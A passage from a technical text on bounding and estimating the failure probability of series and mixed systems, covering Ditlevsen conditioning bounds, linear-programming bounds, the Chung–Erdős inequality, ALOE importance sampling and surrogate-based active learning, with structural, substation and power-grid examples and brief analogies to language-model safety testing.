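Once the reliability indices of the safety margins in a series system are known, correlation between the margins can have little effect on the system index. Ditlevsen and Madsen analyse a frame with three collapse mechanisms, each with β = 4 and with correlations between 0.41 and 0.77. The system index lies between 3.74 and 3.76, compared with 3.73 for independent mechanisms. Correlation between the inputs, such as the strengths at different points of the frame, can still matter because it can greatly change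 the standard deviation of each margin, and therefore each β_i.

### Conditioning on a shared variable

In *System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning*, Ditlevsen (1982) proposed a way to narrow the bounds for systems where most correlations are high. High correlations usually have a common source, such as a load that acts on every member. If one fixes the value of that source, the remaining uncertainties are less strongly correlated and the bounds become narrower. One then averages these bounds over the possible values of the source.

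For tangent planes, let T be a standard normal variable that represents the common source, measured along a unit vector v in standard normal space. Criterion i fails when Z_i = α_i·U reaches β_i, and a_i = α_i·v is the correlation of Z_i with T. The procedure is then:

1. Fix a value T = t. The conditional reliability index of limit state i is (β_i − a_it)/√(1 − a_i²).
2. Calculate the conditional correlations, (ρ_ij − a_ia_j)/√((1 − a_i²)(1 − a_j²)).
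3. Calculate the Ditlevsen bounds from these values, replacing the upper bound with 1 if it is larger.
4. Repeat for other values of t, and average both bounds over the normal distribution of T.

The averages are valid bounds on P_F because the conditional bounds hold for every t. If the events stay in the same order, the averages are also at least as tight as the original bounds, which fix the choice of terms and pairs for all t. The conditional lower bound can keep a term for some values of t and drop it for others, and the conditional upper bound can pair an event with a different partner for each t.

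In the two-roof example from the previous section, T would be the snow load. Each roof has a_i = 0.77, and the correlation between Z_1 and Z_2 is 0.77² = 0.59. The numerator in step 2 is therefore zero, which leaves the two roofs independent.

For the 13-bar truss with a correlation of 0.8, conditioning on the common part of the strengths narrows the bounds on the failure probability from 5.0p–11.7p to 8.2p–10.0p. The exact value is 8.9p. The range for the system index narrows from 4.03–4.22 to 4.06–4.11. The bars here are independent once T is fixed, so the product formula for each t would give the exact answer. The bounds are useful when some correlation remains after conditioning. Ditlevsen compares the method with another that approximates each correlation by a product r_ir_j, which attributes all the dependence to a single common cause.

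The bounds still have some width because fixing T can make failure likely. If the common part of the strengths is very low, each bar may have a conditional failure probability of 10% or more, which makes the bounds wide even for independent bars. Ditlevsen therefore says the original bounds are very narrow only when most correlations are below about 0.5 and the reliability of the whole system is high.

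Conditioning does not require normal variables. A developer who has only pass/fail verdicts could calculate the bounds separately for each kind of prompt, such as medical, legal and programming questions, and average them, weighting each kind by how often it occurs.

### What the probabilities of triples add

The derivation also shows how to use p_ijk, the probability that three failures happen together. For the upper bound, keep two factors of the product instead of one. The i-th event then contributes at most

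p_i − p_ij − p_ik + p_ijk,

for any two earlier events j and k. This is never larger than p_i − p_ij or p_i − p_ik, so the new bound is at least as good as the one from pairs.

*Probability bounds with cherry trees* (2001) develops this idea with graphs in which each new dot connects to two existing dots instead of one. A graph of this kind built from Hunter's tree always gives an upper bound at least as good as Hunter's.

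For the lower bound, the difficulty was that an input with three failures is subtracted too often. The i-th term subtracts the overlaps of F_i with all the earlier events, and these overlaps can themselves overlap. Applying the upper bound for pairs to the overlaps puts part of the excess back:

p_i − Σ_{j<i} p_ij + Σ_{1<j<i} max_{k<j} p_ijk.

As before, a negative term counts as zero.

In the truss with a correlation of 0.8, three given bars all fail with a probability of 3.8% of p. Including these triple failures improves the bounds on P_F from 5.0p and 11.7p to 6.7p and 10.8p, which correspond to system indices of 4.15 and 4.04. Conditioning improves the bounds more for the same truss. Using triples also requires more input, because 13 bars form 286 triples. Their probabilities are all equal here because of symmetry, but in most structures each would need its own calculation. When the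 probabilities are estimated from pass/fail verdicts, triples need more test runs than pairs for the same relative accuracy, because triple failures are rarer.

Ahmed and Koo (1990), in *Improved Reliability Bounds of Structural Systems*, try to gain some of this improvement using only the joint probabilities of pairs. Their method allows for the overlaps between joint failures and takes about as much calculation as the Ditlevsen bounds. But it assumes normally distributed inputs, and the improvement depends on the correlation between the failure modes and on how small the failure probability is.

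## Bounds for general systems by linear programming

For a mixed system, the Ditlevsen bounds require the probability that two cut sets occur together. For the cut sets {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}, this is the probability that all four components fail. An engineer who has data only on single components and pairs doesn't know this probability.

*Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming* (Song and Der Kiureghian, 2003) shows how to bound the failure probability of any system from whatever probabilities the engineer has. *Linear programming* finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities.

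### The unknowns and the constraints

The method treats the probabilities of the system's 2^m states, one for each combination of failures, as the unknowns:

1. Give each state s an unknown probability π_s. These must be zero or positive and add up to 1.
2. Write each known probability as a sum of unknowns. p_i is the sum of π_s over the states in which F_i happens, and p_ij is the sum over the states in which both F_i and F_j happen.
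3. Mark the states in which the system fails. P_F is the sum of π_s over these states.
4. Find the smallest and the largest value of that sum.

Song's three-component illustration has eight states, so p_1 is a sum of four unknown state probabilities and p_12 is a sum of two. An engineer who knows only that p_12 is at most 0.01 writes an inequality instead of an equation, and one who knows nothing about p_12 omits the constraint.

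Every solution of the constraints assigns a probability to each combination of failures and agrees with all the available data. The smallest and largest values of P_F each come from such a solution, so any valid bounds that use the same data, including Ditlevsen's, must contain both values. They therefore can't be narrower than the linear programming bounds, which don't depend on the order of the events.

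Sometimes no solution exists, which means the data contradict each other. Suppose p_4 = 0.01, p_14 = p_24 = 0.008 and p_12 = 0.004. Components 1 and 2 each fail on 80% of the inputs where 4 fails, so they must fail together on at least 60% of those inputs. p_12 must then be at least 0.006, which contradicts the given value of 0.004.

The idea is much older than its use in engineering. In 1854 Boole asked for the limits on the probability of any logical combination of events, given the probabilities of others. Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 that linear programming can be used to compute these limits. Song and Der Kiureghian cite both.

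### A mixed system by hand

Haukaas's four-bridge example, with cut sets {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}, can be solved by hand. Suppose first that the only data are p_i = 0.01 for each bridge. Both cut sets contain bridge 4, so P_F is at most p_4 = 0.01, and it equals 0.01 if all four bridges always close together. If no two ever close together, P_F = 0. The bounds are therefore 0 and 0.01, which are of little use.

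Now suppose the engineer also knows that p_34 = p_12 = p_14 = p_24 = 0.004. Traffic stops whenever bridges 3 and 4 are both closed, so P_F is at least 0.004. The other cut set requires bridges 1 and 2 to be closed, so P_F is at most p_34 + p_12 = 0.008. Both values are attainable:

| Bridges closed | Probability when P_F is lowest | Probability when P_F is highest |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.004 | 0 |
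| 1, 2 and 4 only | 0 | 0.004 |
| 3 and 4 only | 0 | 0.004 |
| 4 only | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 1 only | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 2 only | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 3 only | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| None | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| **P_F** | **0.004** | **0.008** |

The remaining states have probability zero. The rows in which bridge 1 is closed add up to 0.01 in both columns, and similar sums match the other data.

The argument for the upper bound used p_34 and p_12, each with weight 1. A linear-programming solver returns such weights along with its answer. Anyone can then verify the bound by checking that the weighted sum is at least 1 in every state where the system fails and at least 0 in every other state.

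The next table shows how the bounds respond to other data, with p_i = 0.01 throughout.

| Additional data | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| p_34 = 0.004 only | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| The four pairs, but p_34 only known to be between 0.003 and 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| The four pairs | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| The four pairs, and p_13 = p_23 = 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0073 |
| The four pairs, and at most 0.001 for 1, 2 and 4 together | 0.004 | 0.005 |

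The fourth row is surprising because neither {1, 3} nor {2, 3} is part of a cut set. Reaching 0.008 requires bridges 1, 2 and 4 to close together, without bridge 3, with probability 0.004. That uses up all of p_12, p_14 and p_24, so bridge 3 can never close with two others. Its three pairs would then have to close on separate inputs with a total probability of 0.012, but p_3 is only 0.01.

Missing data matter less in some systems than in others. In the earlier language-model example, P_F lies between 0.68% and 0.71% when the pair probabilities are known. If the teams that test for private data and for dangerous instructions never used the same prompts, p_23 would be unknown, but the linear programme would still give bounds of 0.66% and 0.71%.

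### An electrical substation in an earthquake

Song applies the method to a substation with 12 pieces of equipment and 25 cut sets. Each piece fails if the shaking at its position exceeds its capacity. The failures are dependent because the same earthquake shakes all the equipment. The table gives the bounds on the probability that the substation fails.

| Data | Single probabilities | With pairs | With triples |
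|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 to 0.202 | 0.0436 to 0.146 | 0.0616 to 0.0942 |
| Nothing on the tie breaker | 0 to 0.202 | 0.0436 to 0.146 | 0.0615 to 0.0943 |
| Nothing on circuit breaker 1 | 0 to 0.202 | 0.0267 to 0.147 | 0.0395 to 0.136 |
| Circuit breaker 1 fails with probability at most 0.01 | 0 to 0.120 | 0.0267 to 0.0995 | 0.0395 to 0.0701 |

Simulation gives 0.0752 for the first row. Before testing the equipment, an engineer can see from the table that the tie breaker hardly matters, whereas leaving out circuit breaker 1 makes the interval from triples three times as wide. The original breaker fails with a probability of about 0.09. The last row describes a stronger one, so the upper bound in that row can lie below the simulated value.

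Song and Der Kiureghian (2004), in *Reliability of Electrical Substation Equipment Connected by Rigid Bus*, consider a smaller substation with five items and the cut sets {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 5}. They report that the two bounds practically coincide with pairwise probabilities alone, although two of the cut sets contain three items. However, their graph has a linear scale from 0 to 1, which would hide a factor of two between small probabilities like those of the bridges.

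### How much the programme improves on the Ditlevsen bounds

For a series system, linear programming does not always narrow the Ditlevsen bounds. For Sørensen's four limit states, the Ditlevsen bounds are 35.86 × 10⁻⁵ and 36.67 × 10⁻⁵, and linear programming with the same exact pair probabilities gives the same bounds.

The linear programme can include geometric constraints that are not in the formulas. In Sørensen's example, limit states can fail together only if they are consecutive when ordered by angle, so five of the 16 combinations of failure and survival are impossible. Setting the probabilities of these five to zero raises the lower bound to the exact answer, 36.67.

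For the 13-bar truss, linear programming with the pair data alone improves modestly on the Ditlevsen bounds. The truss has 8,192 states, but all the bars are alike, so the unknowns reduce to the 14 probabilities that exactly 0, 1, …, 13 bars yield. With a correlation of 0.8, the Ditlevsen bounds are 5.0p and 11.7p, where p is the failure probability of one bar. Linear programming raises the lower bound to 5.7p and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

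One can check the new lower bound by hand. If N bars yield, then 2N/3 − N(N − 1)/6 is at most 1 for every whole number N, and it is 0 when N = 0. The average of N is the sum of the p_i, and the average of N(N − 1)/2 is the sum of the p_ij. Hence

P_F ≥ (2/3) Σ p_i − (1/3) Σ p_ij = 8.67p − 2.92p ≈ 5.7p.

The exact value is 8.9p, so most of the remaining gap between the bounds comes from missing information about triples and larger groups. For series systems, linear programming mainly avoids having to search for a good ordering of the limit states. It helps more with mixed systems, for which no general formula gives bounds from pair probabilities.

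### The cost, and ways to reduce it

The number of unknowns doubles with each additional event. Ten events give 1,024 unknowns, and 20 give 1,048,576. A direct solution is impossible for 100 events, because they give about 1.3 × 10³⁰ unknowns, too many for any computer to list.

*Discussion of “Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming”* (2005), from Imperial College London, cites earlier studies of the best order for the older formulas. Song and Der Kiureghian's reply, *Closure to “Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming”* (2005), cites work from 1991 on *column generation*, a technique that avoids listing all the states.

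Column generation relies on the fact that an optimal solution needs no more states with positive probability than there are equations. With 100 events and all 4,950 pairs, that is at most 5,051 states. The difficulty is to find the right ones:

1. Solve the programme with a small selection of states.
2. Use the solver's weights to search for a state that would improve the result.
3. Add that state and solve again.
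4. Stop when no such state exists.

The bounds are as tight as those of the full programme, but only if the search finishes. Stopping early can make the interval too narrow, because the missing states might have moved P_F further in either direction. *Linear Programming by Delayed Column Generation for Bounds on Reliability* formulates step 2 as a search over binary variables. The memory this requires grows only polynomially with the number of constraints, so the main limit becomes the number of constraints instead of the number of components.

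#### Splitting the system

Der Kiureghian and Song (2008), in *Multi-scale reliability analysis and updating of complex systems*, divide the system into subsystems. They first bound the subsystem probabilities, then treat each subsystem as a single component of the whole. Song describes a network of four substations with 59 items and 5.76 × 10¹⁷ states. Splitting it into subsystems reduces the problem to 35 linear programmes, the largest with 32,768 unknowns.

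Splitting a system can lose information about pairs of components in different subsystems. Analysing the bridges as two subsystems, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}, leaves out p_13 and p_23. The upper bound therefore stays at 0.008 when all six pair probabilities are known, whereas the full programme gives 0.0073.

Song also uses the four-substation network to identify which items are likely to have failed when the system fails. The probability that an item has failed, given that the system has, is a ratio of two sums, so it isn't linear, but it can still be bounded with a few linear programmes. To find the smallest ratio, one guesses a value λ, minimises the numerator minus λ times the denominator, and takes the ratio at the solution as the next guess. The guesses stop changing when the minimum is zero. For one circuit breaker in the fourth substation, the failure probability rises from 0.0095 to between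 0.51 and 0.66 once the system has failed. For the transformer there, it rises from 0.0023 to between 0.21 and 0.29.

#### Relaxing the programme

A *relaxation* replaces the full programme with a smaller one that allows all the original solutions and possibly some impossible ones, so its bounds are valid but may be wider. Chang and Mori (2013), in *A study on the relaxed linear programming bounds method for system reliability*, devised one for series and parallel systems because the numbers of unknowns and constraints in the full programme both grow too quickly. They later described its results as comparable to those of the full programme, but, unlike the full programme, it doesn't guarantee the narrowest possible bounds.

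*A Study of System Reliability Analysis Using Linear Programming* (Chang and Mori, 2014) splits mixed systems by failure mode, because suitable subsystems can otherwise be hard or impossible to find. It recommends this approach for large systems, especially where other methods don't apply. The modes still have to be combined afterwards, so the approach can lose information in the same way as with the two bridge subsystems.

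For a system that is a union of events, Yang, Alajaji and Takahara give another small linear programme in *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, using the probabilities of single events and of pairs. For N events it has ((N − 1)³ + N + 3)/2 unknowns, which is 3,441 for 20 events and 485,201 for 100. They prove that its bounds are the best possible for up to five events, but the full programme may give tighter bounds for more than five.

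### The Chung–Erdős lower bound

A developer with 100 criteria may not want to solve a programme or search for a good order. K. L. Chung and Paul Erdős published a lower bound in 1952 that needs only two totals, the sum of the p_i and the sum of the p_ij over all pairs with i < j:

P_F ≥ (Σ p_i)² / (Σ p_i + 2 Σ p_ij).

To derive it, let N again be the number of failures on a random input, and let I equal 1 if N is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Then N = N × I. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a product's average is at most the product of the averages of the squares, so the square of the average of N is at most P_F times the average of N². The average of N is Σ p_i. Squaring N counts every failure once and every pair twice, so the average of N² is Σ p_i + 2 Σ p_ij. Dividing by the average of N² gives the bound, which is exact when every failing input causes the same number of failures.

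For the language model with three criteria, the totals are 0.8% and 0.12%, so the bound is 0.8²/(0.8 + 0.24) = 0.62%, which is weaker than the 0.68% from Ditlevsen's formula. For Sørensen's four limit states it is 31.2 × 10⁻⁵, also weaker than Ditlevsen's 35.9 × 10⁻⁵. The bound can be tighter than Ditlevsen's, as in the truss example. The table gives lower bounds on P_F as multiples of p.

| Correlation | Ditlevsen | Chung–Erdős | Linear programme | Exact P_F |
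|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 6.0 |

At high correlations, Ditlevsen's formula leaves out some of the bars, while the Chung–Erdős bound uses all 13. The Chung–Erdős bound is close to the linear programming bound here because the bars are all alike. When a few events dominate, as in Sørensen's example, the two totals in the Chung–Erdős bound do not show which events overlap, and Ditlevsen's formula is the better choice.

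## Errors the bounds do not cover, and a check by sampling

The bounds on P_F are only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute them. A 2% error in a reliability index can push both bounds past the true value.

### A frame whose failure probability lies outside its bounds

Zhao and colleagues show this with the one-storey frame used earlier for the simple bounds. The frame has three uncertain bending strengths and two uncertain loads, all independent and lognormal, and six collapse modes. The limit-state function of the most likely mode is 2M_1 + 2M_2 − 15S_1, where M_1 and M_2 are bending strengths and S_1 is a load. The function is linear in the original variables, but in standard normal space its limit-state surface curves away from the origin, so the tangent plane overestimates p_1.

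The table compares the Ditlevsen bounds from two sets of inputs. Probabilities are times 10⁻⁴.

| Source of the p_i | Range of β_i | p_1 | Lower bound on P_F | Upper bound on P_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent planes | 3.247 to 3.848 | 5.83 | 7.02 | 9.33 |
| First four moments of each g_i | 3.293 to 3.957 | 4.95 | 5.84 | 7.15 |

The simulated value given earlier, 6.15 × 10⁻⁴, has a standard error of 0.08 × 10⁻⁴. The lower bound from the tangent planes is therefore 11 standard errors too high. The second set of inputs also accounts for the skewness and kurtosis of each limit-state function, and its bounds contain the simulated value. (The upper bound of 9.33 is the printed one. The probabilities that Zhao and colleagues list give 8.83, which doesn't affect the argument.)

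The better indices are only 1.4% to 2.8% higher than the first-order ones, but their failure probabilities are 15% to 36% lower. The joint probabilities are also approximate, but their errors can't account for the discrepancy. Even with the largest p_12 that the wedge bounds allow, 0.85 × 10⁻⁴, the first-order lower bound would still be 6.90 × 10⁻⁴.

The error here is on the safe side. If the surfaces curved around the origin instead, the tangent planes would underestimate the p_i, and the upper bound could fall below the true P_F. The interval might be just as narrow, because its width does not measure how accurate the inputs are.

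### A second design point

The usual search for a design point stops at any point that is nearer the origin than the failure points around it. A surface can have several such points. Sørensen gives an example with two dependent inputs, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, where failure happens if 3X_1 + 2X_2 reaches 18. The two inputs are rarely large together, so failure usually comes from one very large input:

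| Point | X_1 | X_2 | β | Φ(−β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the origin | 5.9 | 0.1 | 2.78 | 2.68 × 10⁻³ |
| Second local minimum | 0.1 | 8.8 | 3.50 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Sørensen treats the tangent plane at the second point as another component of a series system. The two planes have a correlation of −0.34 and a joint probability of about 10⁻⁹, so their probabilities add up to P_F = 2.91 × 10⁻³. This gives a system index of 2.758. Numerical integration gives 2.755, or P_F = 2.93 × 10⁻³.

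Leaving out the second design point would make the result about 9% too low. If the search started on the other side and stopped at the second point, the result would be too low by a factor of about 13. Starting the search from several places reduces this risk, but no number of starts guarantees that it finds every design point.

Sørensen also repeats the example with the *Nataf transformation*, which keeps the distribution of each input but approximates their dependence by that of two correlated normal variables. The reliability indices become 2.80 and 3.66, and the two planes together give a failure probability of 2.71 × 10⁻³. Approximating the dependence therefore lowers the estimate almost as much as leaving out the second design point.

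In a parallel system, a second design point creates a second cut set, so it can't simply be added as another component. If F_1 consists of two regions A and B, the system fails when A and F_2 both happen or when B and F_2 both happen.

### Failure modes missing from the list

The six modes of the frame are the most likely ones that a search found, and there may be others. A series system fails if any of its failure events happens, so an unlisted event cannot lower the failure probability, and the lower bound still holds. The upper bound covers only the listed events, so it can be too low by as much as the probability of the missing event.

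If the search had missed the frame's most likely mode, the other five modes would give bounds of 2.60 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.36 × 10⁻⁴ with the better indices. The lower bound would still be valid, but the upper bound would be little more than half of the simulated 6.15 × 10⁻⁴. An incomplete list of modes therefore makes the upper bound, which a safety case relies on, unreliable.

If the list omits a cut set of a mixed system, the true failure probability may exceed the upper bound, though the lower bound still holds. Omitting a component of a parallel system, such as an uncounted safeguard, has the opposite effect. The system then fails less often than it would with only the listed components, so the upper bound still holds but the lower bound may not.

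### Sampling the union

Ordinary simulation does not need the bounds, but it is slow when failures are rare because nearly all the samples are safe. With n samples, the standard error relative to P_F is about 1/√(nP_F). Reducing this error to 1% takes 10 million samples when P_F is 10⁻³ and 10 billion when P_F is 10⁻⁶.

Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, analyse a method that draws only failing inputs. They call it ALOE, for "at least one rare event", and trace it back to work by R. M. Karp and M. Luby in 1983 on counting the members of overlapping sets. For a series system it works as follows:

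1. Choose one failure event at random, taking F_i with probability p_i/Σp_j.
2. Draw an input at random from those on which F_i happens.
3. Count N, the number of failure events that happen on this input, including F_i.
4. Record Σp_j/N.
5. Repeat n times and average the recorded values.

To see why the average is correct, let f(x) be the probability density of the inputs. Given F_i, the density is f(x)/p_i on the inputs where F_i happens and zero elsewhere. Step 1 multiplies this by p_i/Σp_j, so p_i cancels. Adding up over all the events gives the density from which the method draws:

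h(x) = N(x)f(x)/Σp_j.

An input that causes three failures is therefore three times as likely to appear as its ordinary density would suggest, and dividing by N corrects for this. The expected value of each recorded number is

∫ (Σp_j/N) × (N f/Σp_j) dx = ∫ f dx = P_F,

where both integrals run over the inputs on which the system fails. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of samples.

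The variance follows in the same way. The average of the squared value is Σp_j times the integral of f/N over the failing inputs. Since N is at least 1 there, this is at most P_F Σp_j. Subtracting P_F² and dividing by n gives

variance ≤ P_F(Σp_j − P_F)/n.

The relative standard error is then at most √((Σp_j/P_F − 1)/n). Because Σp_j is at most mP_F, the error cannot exceed √((m − 1)/n), however rare the failures are. Owen and colleagues tighten this limit to √((m + 1/m − 2)/(4n)). A system reaches the tighter limit if half of its failing inputs cause one failure and the other half cause all m. For 20 events and 10,000 samples, the tighter limit is 2.1%.

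Sørensen's four limit states, used earlier for the Ditlevsen bounds, show what the samples look like. The sum of the p_i is 52.02 × 10⁻⁵. The geometry of the four planes and the exact pair probabilities determine how often each value of N appears:

| Failures N on the sampled input | Share of samples | Recorded value (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7% | 52.02 |
| 2 | 44.6% | 26.01 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 17.34 |
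| 4 | 0.5% | 13.01 |

The weighted average is 36.67 × 10⁻⁵, which is the exact P_F for the planes. With 1,000 samples, the relative standard error is 1.2%. Ordinary simulation would need about 19 million samples to reach the same error.

### When no overlap appears

If no input sampled by ALOE causes more than one failure, every recorded value equals the union bound, Σp_j, and so does the estimate. The union bound is likely to be accurate in this case. By contrast, ordinary simulation gives a dangerously low estimate of zero when it finds no failures.

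The estimated standard error is then zero, which understates the uncertainty. If 10,000 samples show no overlap, the true share of samples with an overlap could still be about 3 in 10,000. If all these overlaps were double failures, P_F would be 0.015% below the union bound, a negligible difference.

The estimate always lies between Σp_j/m and Σp_j, but it can fall slightly below the largest p_i, which the true P_F cannot do. Owen and colleagues saw this when one event was more likely than all the others combined. The simple bounds are close together in such cases, so there is little need for sampling.

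### Results for power grids

Owen and colleagues developed their analysis for electricity grids. In their model, the grid fails if the electrical phase difference between any two connected nodes exceeds a limit. Random supply and demand follow a joint normal distribution, and the phases depend linearly on them, so every limit state is a plane and its p_i is exact. A model of the Polish grid at its winter peak has 326 random inputs and 5,772 limit states, and one of a large part of the European grid has 509 inputs and 7,936 limit states. Each row of the table is based on 10,000 samples.

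| Grid | Phase limit | Largest p_i | Estimated P_F | Sum of the p_i | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 45° | 3.6 × 10⁻²³ | 3.7 × 10⁻²³ | 4.2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.24% |
| Polish | 36° | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.22% |
| Polish | 26° | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.27% |
| European | 90° | 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |
| European | 36° | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.35% |

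The accuracy hardly changes between probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻²³. The fourth row has a zero because no sample in that run broke two limits. That row uses an unrealistically loose limit, which Owen and colleagues included as a stress test.

For most of these rows, however, the simple bounds already determine P_F to within about 20%. Sampling is most useful in the last row, where the bounds differ by a factor of more than two. In three other grids, a single limit state accounted for nearly all of the failure probability, so sampling was unnecessary.

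The benefit is clearer when many events overlap. In another test, failure means leaving a regular 360-sided polygon that just encloses a circle of radius 6 in standard normal space. The true P_F is 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, and the union bound is 23 times too high. With 1,000 samples, ALOE had a typical error of 2.3%. A standard program based on Genz's method had a typical error of 66%, because it computes the probability of survival, which is very close to 1. For a circle of radius 2, where P_F is 0.135, Genz's method was far more accurate than ALOE.

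### What ALOE requires

ALOE requires the p_i and a way to draw inputs on which a chosen event happens. Both are easy for a plane with index β_i and direction α_i:

1. Draw a standard normal vector z.
2. Draw a number y from the part of the standard normal distribution above β_i.
3. Replace the component of z along α_i with y, which gives z − α_i(α_i·z) + α_iy.

Structural engineers use the same estimator for vibrating structures, which fail if any response crosses its limit at any moment. Each combination of a response and a time step is a separate failure event. *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025) sets out the estimator for linear structures, whose limit states are all planes when the load is normally distributed.

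*First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (2026) treats wind loads that make the limit states quadratic. It uses *line sampling* to obtain the p_i and the conditional samples. This method follows random lines parallel to a chosen direction, finds where each line enters the failure region, and averages the normal probability beyond those points.

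If the p_i are slightly wrong but the conditional samples are correct, each event's contribution to the estimate is wrong by the same percentage as its p_i. So if every p_i is within 10% of its true value, the expected estimate is within 10% of P_F.

When the true surfaces are curved, sampling from their tangent planes accurately measures the overlap between the planes but does not correct the error from replacing the surfaces with planes. For the one-storey frame, ALOE would converge to the failure probability of the six planes, which is higher than the simulated value for the frame. ALOE also cannot find a failure mode that is missing from the list.

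A developer who has only pass/fail verdicts must estimate each p_i by counting, which is imprecise when there are few test cases. To collect failing prompts, the developer must also run the model until it fails, so ALOE saves no model runs. It can still save reviewing time, because reviewers need to check the remaining criteria only on prompts that have already failed one.

### Normal densities centred on the design points

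When the p_i are unknown, an engineer can draw input samples u from normal distributions centred on the design points and test each sample with the true limit-state functions. Let φ be the joint standard normal density of the inputs, and let h be the weighted average of the densities centred on the design points. The estimate of P_F is the average of φ(u)/h(u) over all samples, with safe samples counted as zero.

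This is a form of *importance sampling*, which draws more often from important regions and weights the samples to correct for doing so. It needs no p_i, and it accounts for curvature because it checks each sample against the functions g_i themselves. Sørensen tests the method, using one design point, on a reinforced concrete beam with seven uncertain inputs. With 100,000 samples, ordinary simulation gives a failure probability of 3.50 × 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of 0.59 × 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling gives 3.37 × 10⁻⁴ with a standard error of 0.02 × 10⁻⁴.

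Sørensen warns that centring all the samples on one point is inefficient when there are several design points. In the example with two exponential inputs, if every sample comes from a normal density centred on the first design point, only about one in 220,000 lands beyond the tangent plane at the second. A run of 10,000 samples would therefore almost certainly miss that region, and its standard error would not reflect the omission. If a sample did land at the second design point, its weight would be about 60,000 times that of a sample at the first, so the estimate would jump.

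The remedy is to sample from a mixture with one centre at each known design point. Under one rule that Sørensen gives, each centre's share of the samples is proportional to the normal density there, and so to exp(−β_i²/2). In this example, the second point receives about 950 of 10,000 samples.

A sample's weight can be computed with either the whole mixture h or only the density that produced the sample. If the weight uses only that density, a sample from one centre that lands near another can receive a very large weight. According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021), using the whole mixture never gives a higher variance when each density supplies one sample. Using the whole mixture requires evaluating every density at every sample, but this takes little time compared with running a structural model.

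Owen and colleagues first considered such a mixture of shifted densities for the power grids, but chose to sample from the failure events because the mixture wastes samples on safe inputs and gives less control over the weights. In their method, ALOE, the largest possible weight is m times the smallest. A mixture has no such limit because a failure region far from every centre can receive either no samples or a few with huge weights.

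The spread of the densities matters as well. In another of Sørensen's examples, each run drew 10,000 samples around one design point with a different standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of the sampling density | Estimated failure probability | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 2.32 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 2.34 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 × 10⁻⁴ |

The narrowest density gives a result more than three of its own standard errors below the other two. Its samples rarely reach the outer parts of the failure region, where the weights are largest, so the estimate and its apparent error are both too low. Elvira and Martino say the usual safe practice is to spread the sampling density more widely than seems necessary. They also discuss the *effective sample size*, a common diagnostic that falls when a few samples carry most of the weight. A low value indicates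 a problem, but the samples can miss an important region even when the value is high.

### When each evaluation is expensive

A single evaluation of g_i may take hours if it requires a detailed structural simulation, which makes even 10,000 samples unaffordable. Engineers then replace each g_i with a *surrogate*, a cheap approximation fitted to a few runs of the real model. Moustapha, Parisi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning*, choose these runs one small batch at a time:

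1. Evaluate each g_i on a small set of widely spread inputs.
2. Fit a separate surrogate to each g_i. They use Gaussian processes, which predict a value and a standard deviation for every input.
3. Estimate P_F by sampling from the surrogates.
4. Among the sampled inputs, find those where it is least certain whether the system fails. These have a predicted system value close to zero, a large standard deviation, or both.
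5. Group these inputs into clusters, which often correspond to different failure modes, and take one input from each.
6. For each chosen input, run only the g_i that contributes most to the uncertainty about the system.
7. Refit the surrogates and repeat until the system index has changed by less than 0.5% three times in a row.

The surrogates are separate because a single surrogate for the whole system would have to reproduce sharp bends. In a series system, for example, the system value is the smallest of the g_i, so it bends wherever a different g_i becomes the smallest. The method works for any combination of series and parallel parts because it only needs a rule that turns the values of the g_i into a system value.

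Moustapha and colleagues count every evaluation of a single g_i as one run. On a standard test with four limit states and a P_F of 4.48 × 10⁻³, their method needed 27 runs, compared with 61 to 63 for earlier system methods. For a roof truss with three limit states, it needed 51 runs instead of 114 to 125. In both cases, the method modeled each g_i with a Gaussian process built around a fitted polynomial trend.

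Their largest example is a power line with seven towers and 40 uncertain inputs. Three towers are essential, and the other four form parallel routes. The method needed about 250 to 300 runs and came within about 1% of the reference index of 3.28. The reference calculation took 2.4 million evaluations of the full system.

The stopping rule does not guarantee that the estimate has reached the true P_F. With ordinary Gaussian processes, the roof calculation stopped after 43 runs with an estimate of 3.89 × 10⁻³, which is 14% above the reference value of 3.42 × 10⁻³. A stricter rule reduced the error in the reliability index from 1.6% to about 0.4% but increased the number of runs to 59.

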